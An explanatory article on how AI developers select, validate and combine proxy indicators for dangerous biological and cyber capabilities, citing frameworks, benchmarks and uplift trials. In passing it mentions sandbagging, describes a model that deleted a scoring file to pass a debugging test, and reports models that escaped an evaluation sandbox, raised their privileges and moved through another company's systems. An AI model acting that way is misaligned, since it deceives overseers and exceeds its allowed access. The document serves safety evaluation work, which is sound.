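# Selecting and combining proxy indicators for dangerous capabilities in AI evaluations

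## What proxy indicators are and which decisions rest on them

A proxy indicator is a measurable quantity that serves as evidence about something an evaluator cannot measure directly. In AI safety, it is usually evidence about a dangerous capability, an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, such as developing working software exploits or guiding the production of a pathogen. Proxy indicators include question sets, simulated attacks and trials with human volunteers. They resemble the key risk indicators that risk managers watch in other industries. AI developers rely on proxy indicators when deciding whether to release a model, which safeguards it needs, and sometimes whether to continue training it.

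Evaluators cannot test dangerous capabilities directly, because the test itself would be harmful. They cannot ask a novice to make a working biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or let a model attack a live power grid. Even the most realistic simulations often use proxies for legal and safety reasons, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, on its members' practices.

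In biology, a typical proxy is a set of questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, describes such questions for five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. An uplift trial is a slower but better proxy, in which novices carry out safe laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success is the uplift. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. These exercises cover only part of what a real attacker does.

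### From threat model to decision

Getting from a danger in the world to a decision about a model takes five steps: a threat model, a proxy task, a score, a threshold and the decision itself. Each step requires an assumption. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out most of these assumptions in *Declare and Justify* and argued that developers should have to defend them in public.

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. OpenAI's threat model for biology centres on a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who wants to create a known biological threat and already has the tools that existed in 2021. The evaluator assumes that the threat model includes every important route to the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might justify this assumption for human misuse if they understand the routes as well as the attackers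 do. They think the assumption is much harder to justify for an AI system acting on its own, which might notice routes that no human has considered.

The evaluator derives a proxy task from the threat model, here troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. This step assumes that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example of how this assumption can fail. Experts may agree that inventing a new biological threat is a bottleneck, so developers test whether models can invent one. A model that fails this test could still help an attacker with another step that nobody tested.

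The score depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to do its best through prompts, tools, extra training and a scaffold (software that lets the model run code, keep notes and try again). Evaluators assume they have drawn out roughly as much capability as an attacker could. OpenAI tries to make this assumption hold by testing at the highest-capability settings, with the best scaffolds available, and with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

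The word "threshold" has two meanings here. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. Developers state this threshold in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, is meaningful help to the novice described above. A test needs a number, however, and developers often set that number low enough to serve as an alert threshold, which is a level on an indicator that triggers closer testing before the model reaches the capability threshold. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety margin.

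The choice of threshold determines which models get closer testing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes reference scores for ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols. Human experts score 79 percent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 and GPT-4o 57.4. (Both models date from 2024, and later ones have overtaken them.) A threshold at the experts' level would clear both models, while a threshold of 65 would clear only GPT-4o and send o1-preview to closer testing. METR leaves the number blank but advises developers to set it well below the scores of both human experts and the reference models, which would flag both models. Whatever number they choose, developers assume that a score on the test corresponds to a level of danger in the world. The Frontier Model Forum counts translating scores into levels of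 danger among the hardest parts of the work.

The last link, from threshold to decision, depends on there still being time to act. Developers who want warning about future models test for precursor capabilities, which are simpler skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursors are prerequisites for the dangerous capability and the gap between the two is wide enough to fit a round of testing. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no method exists to predict the size of that gap, or even whether there is one.

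They conclude that development should halt wherever a developer cannot justify the assumptions, though one can accept their list of assumptions without accepting that policy. They argue conceptually and don't estimate how often each link fails, but their argument does show how quickly doubts accumulate. Suppose an evaluator gives each of the five links a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chain holds with probability 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. Both the 90 percent figure and the independence are artificial, but the example shows that an evaluator who is fairly confident in every step may have little reason to trust the conclusion.

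### The cheap screen and the deeper assessment

The better proxies are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can finish automated benchmark comparisons within days, that tests of a specific bottleneck take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and that simulations of a whole threat scenario may cost too much to run for every model. Developers therefore start with a screen, an inexpensive set of tests that they use to decide whether to run the deeper assessment.

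Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, screens models with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that every model in scope must take before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming (experts playing the attacker) or a wet-laboratory study. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

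Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reserves screening for later versions of a frontier model and for models behind the frontier. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. To screen a model, staff look at its origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks, and may add light versions of the "early warning evaluations" that form the core of a full assessment. If a new version's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety, it goes through the full assessment again. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Version 3.1, of April 2026, is the newest listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page.

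The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's and Microsoft's frameworks among those in which capability assessments inform decisions about safeguards and further development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published policies, quotes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as pairing "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". That wording appears to predate version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect in February 2026.

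METR's template policy for developers well behind the frontier consists almost entirely of the screen. A model counts as safe to develop and deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if it scores below every threshold on two lists of benchmarks, one general and one covering weapons, hacking and AI research, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, the fuller measures take effect.

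OpenAI's handling of its model Astra followed a similar course in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that, given recent test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of its two thresholds. OpenAI then ran more evaluations and by 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, had concluded that Astra met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

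Screening models before assessing them in depth saves money, but the deeper assessment can correct only the screen's false alarms. It will probably expose these after some weeks of work, whereas a dangerous model that the screen misses gets no deeper assessment. For example, OpenAI's advisory group may recommend no further action when the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds. Such decisions depend most on the crudest proxies. To guard against this, OpenAI runs periodic deep dives that check the automated tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to send too many models on for further assessment, since missing a capability does more harm than running an unnecessary test.

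### What success and failure on a test can prove

When a model completes a task, the result sets a lower bound on its capability. Failure is far weaker evidence of what the model can't do, because the fault may lie with the prompt or the tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which a low score understated a model's capability. In the first results on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt, about fourteen times the original rate, and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

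Developers still need a way to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For this they can use a rule-out test, in which the model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks the capability. METR's template sets two conditions for such a test. First, the task must look like a prerequisite for the capability, so that a system unable to do the task very likely lacks the capability. Second, the model must fail robustly, even after the kind of effort that a malicious actor with its weights and code might make, including training it on harmful tasks, linking several copies together and connecting the most helpful tools.

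Barnett and Thiergart rightly deny that any of this yields an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody can tell whether better elicitation would get more out of it. For misuse, however, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this is possible in principle, but doubt that current evaluations achieve it. The argument does not extend to a system that acts on its own, because such a system may use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out, or may underperform on purpose ("sandbagging").

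A claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs to specify the attacker, the level of effort and the date. The claim also goes out of date, and METR's template calls for a new evaluation at least every six months and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one evaluated.

### Tests that rise together

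A simple screen can stand in for a resource-intensive assessment only if their results tend to agree. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends screening with benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can make inferences about high-risk domains without testing each one exhaustively. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| Model | Science questions (%) | Biology protocols (%) | Capture-the-flag (%) |
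|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 4 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 8 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 66 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The calculation multiplies each model's difference from the average on one test by its difference from the average on the other, then adds up the products. It divides that total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. For science and biology this gives 850/√(1000 × 850), or 0.92. For science and capture-the-flag it gives 0.85.

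Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not the sizes of their scores. Science and capture-the-flag put all five models in the same order, so their rank correlation is exactly 1. Science and biology order C and D differently, which lowers their rank correlation to 0.9. Which test follows the science questions more closely therefore depends on which of the two measures is used. Rank correlation suits a screen that only has to pick out the most capable models, but it doesn't measure how far apart their scores are. Between A and B, ten more points in science go with two more points in capture-the-flag, while between D and E the same ten points go with forty-six. An evaluator who predicted E's capture-the-flag score from its science score could therefore be far off, despite the perfect rank correlation.

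Knowing science need not help a model break into computers, but scores on such different tests can still agree because of an underlying factor. E may just be a more capable model than A, through more training or better methods, which would raise all its scores. Researchers speak of a general capability factor when a single underlying dimension accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks. But a model trained mainly on biological sequences could do poorly on the science questions and still be dangerous, which is why METR's template excludes specially trained models from its low-effort route.

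Selecting and combining indicators on this basis raises problems of validity, overlap and warning time. An indicator is valid if its score tracks the danger. Agreement with other benchmarks does not establish validity, because a shared factor can make tests agree even when none of them tracks the danger. A valid test can also stop being useful through saturation, when capable models all score near the maximum. Overlap is the degree to which indicators repeat one another. An evaluator who treats E's three high scores as three separate pieces of evidence will be too confident. Warning time is the interval between the indicator's signal and the arrival of the capability. The common factor that makes an easy-to-run screen informative can also eliminate this interval because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a precursor and the dangerous capability may appear together if a third factor drives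 both.

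## Deriving candidate indicators from a threat model

Evaluators need a list of candidate indicators before they can check them for validity or overlap. They can draw candidates from existing benchmarks or derive them from the harm. Benchmarks are quicker to collect, but many were created because the task was easy to score. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with the decision that the results will inform, then moving to the harm. Their advice comes from practice in cybersecurity testing, and they leave experimental checks of it to future work.

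### From the steps of a harm to a list of measurements

In Gekker and colleagues' running example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The official fears that it could help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure, and considers only one country over the coming year. These limits reduce the work, since the official can skip scenarios about attacking nuclear plants if the country has none. The example then narrows the threat to insiders, meaning developers who work at the sites.

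The evaluator first lists the steps needed to cause the harm. For a cyberattack, these are roughly learning about the target, getting into its network, moving from the first computer to more important ones, and doing damage there.

Next, the evaluator finds the steps that stop this attacker today. The insider can already program, knows the site and works inside its network, so the early steps are no obstacle. Gekker and colleagues therefore drop general programming and outside reconnaissance from the list. They keep lateral movement, which here means the skill of getting from one computer in a network to others while still being able to run malicious code.

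*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's means of causing harm to a ladder that has to reach a gate. Attackers start with some rungs, such as money, expertise or access, and AI may add others, but the harm becomes feasible only when the ladder reaches the gate. The same model could complete the ladder for a trained expert and leave a novice far short, so indicators chosen for one kind of attacker may not suit another.

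The evaluator then asks which of the remaining obstacles an AI system could remove. The system might write code, explain a method or find out why a procedure failed, but it cannot supply uranium or a laboratory. Among the obstacles it could remove, Gekker and colleagues prioritize bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, and any obstacle whose removal would let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

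The last step is to list what could be measured for each obstacle. For the insider, Gekker and colleagues suggest testing whether the system can write code that moves through a network and does damage in 10 percent of attempts. They would run the test against the security products that the country's standards require. They want experts to agree on such a threshold while designing the test, because a dispute over what counts as dangerous is much worse after the results are known.

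Turning a capability from the threat model into a test usually requires a compromise. Suppose the capability is finding unknown flaws in software, and the test gives the model code that contains a flaw. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may solve the task from memory. If the flaw is public but was not in the training data, a model with internet access can look it up. Cutting off internet access prevents that but makes the test less realistic, since attackers are online. An evaluator might reasonably run the test both with and without internet access and record the limitations of each version.

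### What the kinds of indicator cost and how close they come

Evaluators can often use several kinds of measurement for the same obstacle. The comparison below ranks these kinds roughly, and a particular test can be cheaper or better than is typical of its kind.

| Kind of indicator | Cost and speed | Closeness to the harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Low; hours or days | Distant | A lucky guess scores the same as understanding |
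| Expert troubleshooting questions | Low to run, high to write | Somewhat nearer | Nobody carries out the answer |
| Agent tasks, in which the model uses tools | Moderate; fast once the environment exists | Nearer, because the model produces working files or code | The model may find an unintended shortcut |
| Simulated networks | High to build and maintain | Near, for cyberattacks | Real defenders and security products are hard to imitate |
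| Human uplift trials | High; weeks or months | Near, because people do equivalent work | Samples are small, and newer models may appear before the results |
| Staff surveys | Low; days | Near for automated AI research, distant for most other harms | People can misjudge how much a tool helps them |
| Records of real use | Low to moderate; continuous | Nearest | They begin after release and miss concealed use |

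Staff surveys are particularly well suited to the threat model in which AI speeds up AI research, because the developer's own researchers do that work and can report how much of it the model has taken over. Surveys are less useful for threat models involving biological weapons, since these researchers can't report much about them from their own work.

Shortcuts do occur in agent tasks. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test that scored a model on whether its output matched the contents of a certain file. The model deleted the file, submitted nothing and received a nearly perfect score. They recommend working out every kind of output that would pass before trusting a test's stated difficulty.

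Running costs can also be misleading because they leave out the cost of getting a baseline to compare scores with. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, built a biology test that software scores automatically, so they can run it on many models. To interpret the scores, they also paid biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience $200 per task, and the biologists worked for 175 hours in total.

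### A biological example

The table below applies the procedure to a novice who wants to do dangerous biological work. It lists only broad stages, and the candidate indicators range from cheap ones that are far removed from the threat to expensive ones that are close to it.

| What the novice lacks | Candidate indicator | What the model or person does | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
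| Background knowledge | WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), biology questions | Picks one of four answers | Whether the model could recall or use the knowledge unprompted |
| Ability to read and correct protocols | LAB-Bench, including the ProtocolQA questions | Interprets figures and finds faults in procedures | Whether the corrected procedure works |
| Experts' practical know-how | Virology Capabilities Test | Answers hard troubleshooting questions | Whether a novice could act on the answer |
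| Skill with biological software and equipment | ABC-Bench | Designs DNA fragments and programs a laboratory robot | Most work by hand |
| Ability to finish the work at the bench | Laboratory uplift trial | Novices carry out safe, equivalent tasks | The dangerous material itself |

Developers use several of these indicators together. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses the safety of a small open-weight coding model, includes WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. It also includes private question sets that Meta built as proxies for work on harmful agents. Private tests are useful at every stage because a model may have seen public questions during training.

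ABC-Bench is the clearest example of tests that follow the steps leading to harm. Each of its three tasks covers one step in a possible path to obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. In one, the model designs DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence. Another concerns the screening of DNA orders, and in the third the model writes code for a robot to join fragments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks leave many steps untested.

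All eight models tested beat the median expert on each task, apart from tasks where a model refused every attempt. The experts averaged 0.33 out of 1 on designing fragments, while the models scored between 0.70 and 1.00. On the robot task, the experts averaged 0.20 and the models scored between 0.51 and 1.00. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage because the experts had to solve everything by writing code within five hours. They would normally have used a design program for some of the work, and several lost points through programming mistakes.

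Three of the models refused every attempt at the screening task, and Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of the scores. A blank in their results therefore does not mean that the model lacks the skill. OpenAI tries to avoid this kind of gap by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

Liu and colleagues also made one indicator more realistic by running a model's code on a physical robot. A human assistant described the set-up, passed error messages back to the model and started the machine. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs produced the intended DNA. Three runs of a standard technique are a small check, but they show that success in the simulator can carry over to a physical robot.

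The last two stages of the table can give very different results. According to CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether participants completed multi-stage work. An evaluator with only the written protocols would not have known about the obstacles that remained in the laboratory.

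### A cybersecurity example

Cybersecurity tests can resemble the harm more closely, because an attack on a simulated computer uses the same commands as an attack on a real one. Meta tested its Code World Model and three other open-weight models (Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b) on most of the steps in such an attack.

| Step of an attack | Candidate indicator | Results for the four models |
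|---|---|---|
| Knowing the field | WMDP, cybersecurity questions | 61.4 to 70.5 percent correct |
| Exploiting a single weakness | Cybench, 40 capture-the-flag tasks | 7 to 11 tasks solved |
| Turning a flaw into working attack code | Meta's own set of 12 exploit tasks | 1 or 2 tasks solved |
| Taking over a whole computer | 10 practice machines from the website Hack The Box | No machine taken over |
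| Moving through an organisation's network | Multi-step range, a simulated network of several computers | No test |

For the three middle rows, Meta gave each model ten 15-minute attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. That suits a threat model in which an attacker can try again. However, the models had only basic tools, and Meta warns that richer tools might have brought out more ability. The scores also come from four open-weight models, not frontier models. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks frontier models complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

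The empty last row matters because Meta's own threat model includes the automated takeover of a well-protected company's network. Meta lists the lack of a realistic corporate network as a limitation. It concludes that releasing the model would add little risk because similar models are already available and perform about as well or better. That comparison only requires the simpler tests to rank the models in the same order as the missing test would. However, the simpler tests rank the models somewhat differently from one another. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the knowledge questions and lowest on Cybench, while the reverse was true of gpt-oss-120b. With four models and fairly small differences, this could be chance, but it is a reason to want a test of the last step.

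Some evidence about that step comes from an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal evaluation escaped their test environment, raised their own access privileges and moved across systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. An incident like this is about as close to the harm as an indicator can be, but it comes far too late to warn of it.

Even a realistic-looking task can measure the wrong skill. Gekker and colleagues point out that CSAW, a capture-the-flag competition whose tasks several evaluations have used, includes general computer science puzzles, such as solving a maze. Solving these does not show that a model has any dangerous skill. Each task on the list should therefore correspond to a step in the attack, regardless of which competition it came from.

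### Graded scores instead of pass or fail

The Hack The Box results also show how much a yes-or-no indicator can hide. By the number of machines taken over, all four models scored zero, and an evaluator could not have said whether they were close or hopeless. Meta also counted intermediate steps, and there the models completed 41 to 54 percent on average. (This count is generous, since Meta told the models which kinds of weakness were present and supplied the result of any step they failed.)

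METR has argued for going further and using a measure that is continuous and evenly spaced. A developer can plot such a measure against training compute, extend the trend to the next model, state a safety margin in the same units, and see how close it is to needing stronger safeguards. A single yes-or-no test only changes from no to yes, possibly when the safeguards should already be in place.

Even spacing is harder to achieve than continuity. The percentage of tasks solved is already fairly continuous, but it depends on which tasks happen to be in the set, and fifty extra easy ones would raise every model's score. METR's draft protocol for testing autonomous abilities deals with this by sorting tasks into levels according to how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 those of 4 to about 15 minutes, and each further level multiplies the time by four. The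 evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get a total L. The corresponding time in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

Since every level has the same weight, adding more tasks to one level should leave a model's expected score roughly where it was.

One of METR's invented examples is a model with success rates of 1, 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 on levels 0 to 4, and zero on the week-long and month-long tasks above them. These rates total 4.47, which gives a score of about 8.2 hours. Another invented model has rates of 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on the same seven levels, which total 3.7 and give a score of 2.8 hours. The second model scores lower even though it completes a fifth of the month-long tasks, which in METR's scheme include breaking into a network and turning it into a botnet (a set of hijacked computers under one attacker's control).

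The score may still be the right tool for tracking progress. But under a threat model in which one success is enough, the second model looks more dangerous, and an evaluator would also want to see the rates for each level. METR also acknowledges that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model, and that nobody had verified the formula by experiment when METR proposed it.

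### One measurement for each stage of misuse

An evaluator can use a separate measurement for each stage of the threat model and report the results side by side instead of summing them. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a person who misuses a chatbot through its ordinary interface. That person has to draw on the model's hazardous knowledge, get past its refusals and obtain an answer specific enough to act on. The paper tests 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology.

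They measure knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions and item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b the question's difficulty. The 0.25 is the chance of guessing right among four options. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 62.5 percent chance of success.

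To test the second stage, defence, another model plays the attacker in 298 scenarios, adapting to the replies and raising the pressure over five rounds. A judge model then scores each conversation from 0 to 100, where higher means stronger defence. The third stage, harm, is measured in two ways on a separate set of 200 open-ended requests. The first is the share of requests that yield no usable content, through a refusal or an empty reply. The second is the severity of the remaining answers, also scored from 0 to 100.

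Jin and colleagues report these results as a profile because any one of them would be misleading on its own. A model may have extensive knowledge but refuse to share it, or it may refuse almost every request but give a very dangerous answer when it does comply. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost identical in knowledge (0.01 apart on the ability scale) but scored 89.9 and 60.2 on defence.

They also argue that adding the numbers would be meaningless because their units differ. This objection is weak on its own, because one could first put the results on a common scale. A better reason not to add them is that the importance of each stage depends on the attacker. Someone who has a copy of the model's weights can train the refusals away, so a high defence score gives little reassurance under that threat model.

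Within the harm stage, Jin and colleagues compute a single figure, expected harm, by multiplying the share of requests answered by the severity of the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every request with a severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. Claude Opus 4.8 left 18 percent unanswered and had a severity of 77.96, so its expected harm was 0.82 × 77.96, or 63.9, which makes it look safer. But 17 of those 18 percentage points were empty replies, which probably came from a filter outside the model. If only explicit refusals count as unanswered, and the empty replies are assigned the model's average severity, its expected harm rises to 77.2, higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

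The profile has weaknesses at each stage. Only 304 of the knowledge questions concern specifically hazardous material, although the models ranked in much the same order when tested on those alone. On a sample of 50 conversations and 50 harmful answers, the judge model's scores were on average 23.8 points higher than those of three human experts for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to state how dangerous any of them is. They also leave out AI agents that work alone for long periods, so a developer worried about those would need a different set of stages.

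### Key risk indicators inside and outside the model

FUSE's defence score measures a safeguard, while its knowledge score measures a risk that a safeguard has to contain. Risk managers distinguish the two. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines key risk indicators as measurable proxies for risks, and key control indicators as measurable signals of how well the safeguards work. Their thresholds are paired, so if a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own.

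The risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer has undertaken not to exceed, links the two parts of a pair. In a fictional example, a model that reaches 60 percent on Cybench must have a certain level of security around it to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in damage below 1 percent. Any two of these quantities determine the third. With weaker security, the developer would have to accept either a lower Cybench threshold or more risk.

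No current benchmark includes such a conversion into dollars and probabilities. Campos and colleagues suggest building one from the tasks that a panel of experts thinks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of a particular success by 10 percentage points. This at least starts from the harm, but the benchmark can only be as good as the experts' judgement, and Campos and colleagues admit that such links remain difficult to establish.

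Risk can also rise while the model stays the same. They therefore recommend indicators outside the model, such as growing criminal use of language models for cyberattacks, or better tools and scaffolds that others build around existing models. After release, a developer can count real incidents in its own service logs. Starting from benchmarks would not have produced these indicators, because benchmark scores don't change when criminals find a better way to use an old model.

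Few developers had committed to anything so definite by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, each from 0 (no mention) to 100 percent (exemplary). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest on describing risk thresholds in words, with 50 percent each. Eight developers scored 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds. Ten scored that low on monitoring risk outside the model, where Google DeepMind led with 50 percent. Anthropic's grade predates its rewritten policy of February 2026.

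Vague thresholds scored low because outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed them. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful, so the developer can decide after seeing the results. Stelling and colleagues single out OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement as more definite. It applies when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the pace lasts for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but that is something they could measure.

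The grades have limitations. SaferAI produced both the standard and the assessment, and it also helped one of the 12 developers, G42, write its framework. The assessors read only the frameworks, so a developer with good unpublished practices could score badly. They also graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a developer could score well with a precise threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

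## Checking that an indicator tracks the dangerous capability

Deriving an indicator carefully doesn't guarantee that it tracks the dangerous capability. Psychologists have the same difficulty with personality, which they can study only through noisy tools such as survey questions. They use the term construct validity for how accurately a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Evaluators can check an indicator's construct validity in four ways.

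| Check | How to run it |
|---|---|
| Does the indicator predict a measure closer to the harm? | Run both on the same models, or write down what the indicator implies for the closer measure and then run that |
| Does it add anything beyond general capability? | Remove from both scores whatever general capability predicts, and correlate what is left |
| Does it still separate current models? | Compare the gaps between their scores with the margin of error |
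| Is its scoring sound? | Read transcripts, recheck the answer key, reword questions, and score a strategy that takes no skill |

Models keep improving, so an indicator that passes these checks this year may fail them next year.

### Predicting a measure closer to the harm

If the indicator and the more direct measure of the dangerous capability are both automated tests, an evaluator can run them on the same twenty models and correlate the scores. Evaluators can rarely do this with an uplift trial, which takes months and covers one set of models. They can still record how much uplift the benchmark scores suggest before running the trial, then compare that prediction with the result.

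*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far, the 153-participant trial mentioned earlier. The researchers chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that did well on biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If such scores tracked uplift, novices with these models should have done far better than novices without them.

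The participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. 77 of them, chosen at random, could use the models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a real laboratory on safe tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core series of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

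Before the results were known, the researchers had assumed certain completion rates to decide how many people to recruit. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had also made predictions.

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only (%) | With models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0 | 27.0 |
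| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Both predictions were that the models would more than double the completion rate, but five people finished with the internet alone and four with the models. An evaluator therefore can't infer from benchmark scores that a model gives novices a large uplift in the lab, even when the model outscores experts.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and its result doesn't show that the uplift was zero. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

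After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with the AI models. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI models could also have reduced success. For the core sequence, the interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35. With the internet alone, 6.6 percent finished the sequence, so the interval implies a completion rate between 4.6 and 15.5 percent with the AI models. These results don't rule out a doubling, though a fivefold increase looks very unlikely for these models and these novices.

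Graded measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Results were very different for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Some of the models were also used in the laboratory trial. The two ratios aren't directly comparable because one measures accuracy and the other laboratory completion, but an evaluator who had checked a benchmark only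 against written tasks would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory. Models working alone also often beat the novices who were using them, so novices were failing to draw on some of the models' capability even without laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues suggest one reason. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. It is tempting to put the rest down to manual skill, but a later reanalysis makes that harder. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. But many had requested several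 DNA fragments, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used fragments and a method that could have worked. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41 percent, not 21. (The 29 may also have been the more able participants, so this is probably a generous figure.)

Choosing the fragments is a purely computational step, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. So part of the gap between benchmark and laboratory results came from errors that a better benchmark could have caught. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

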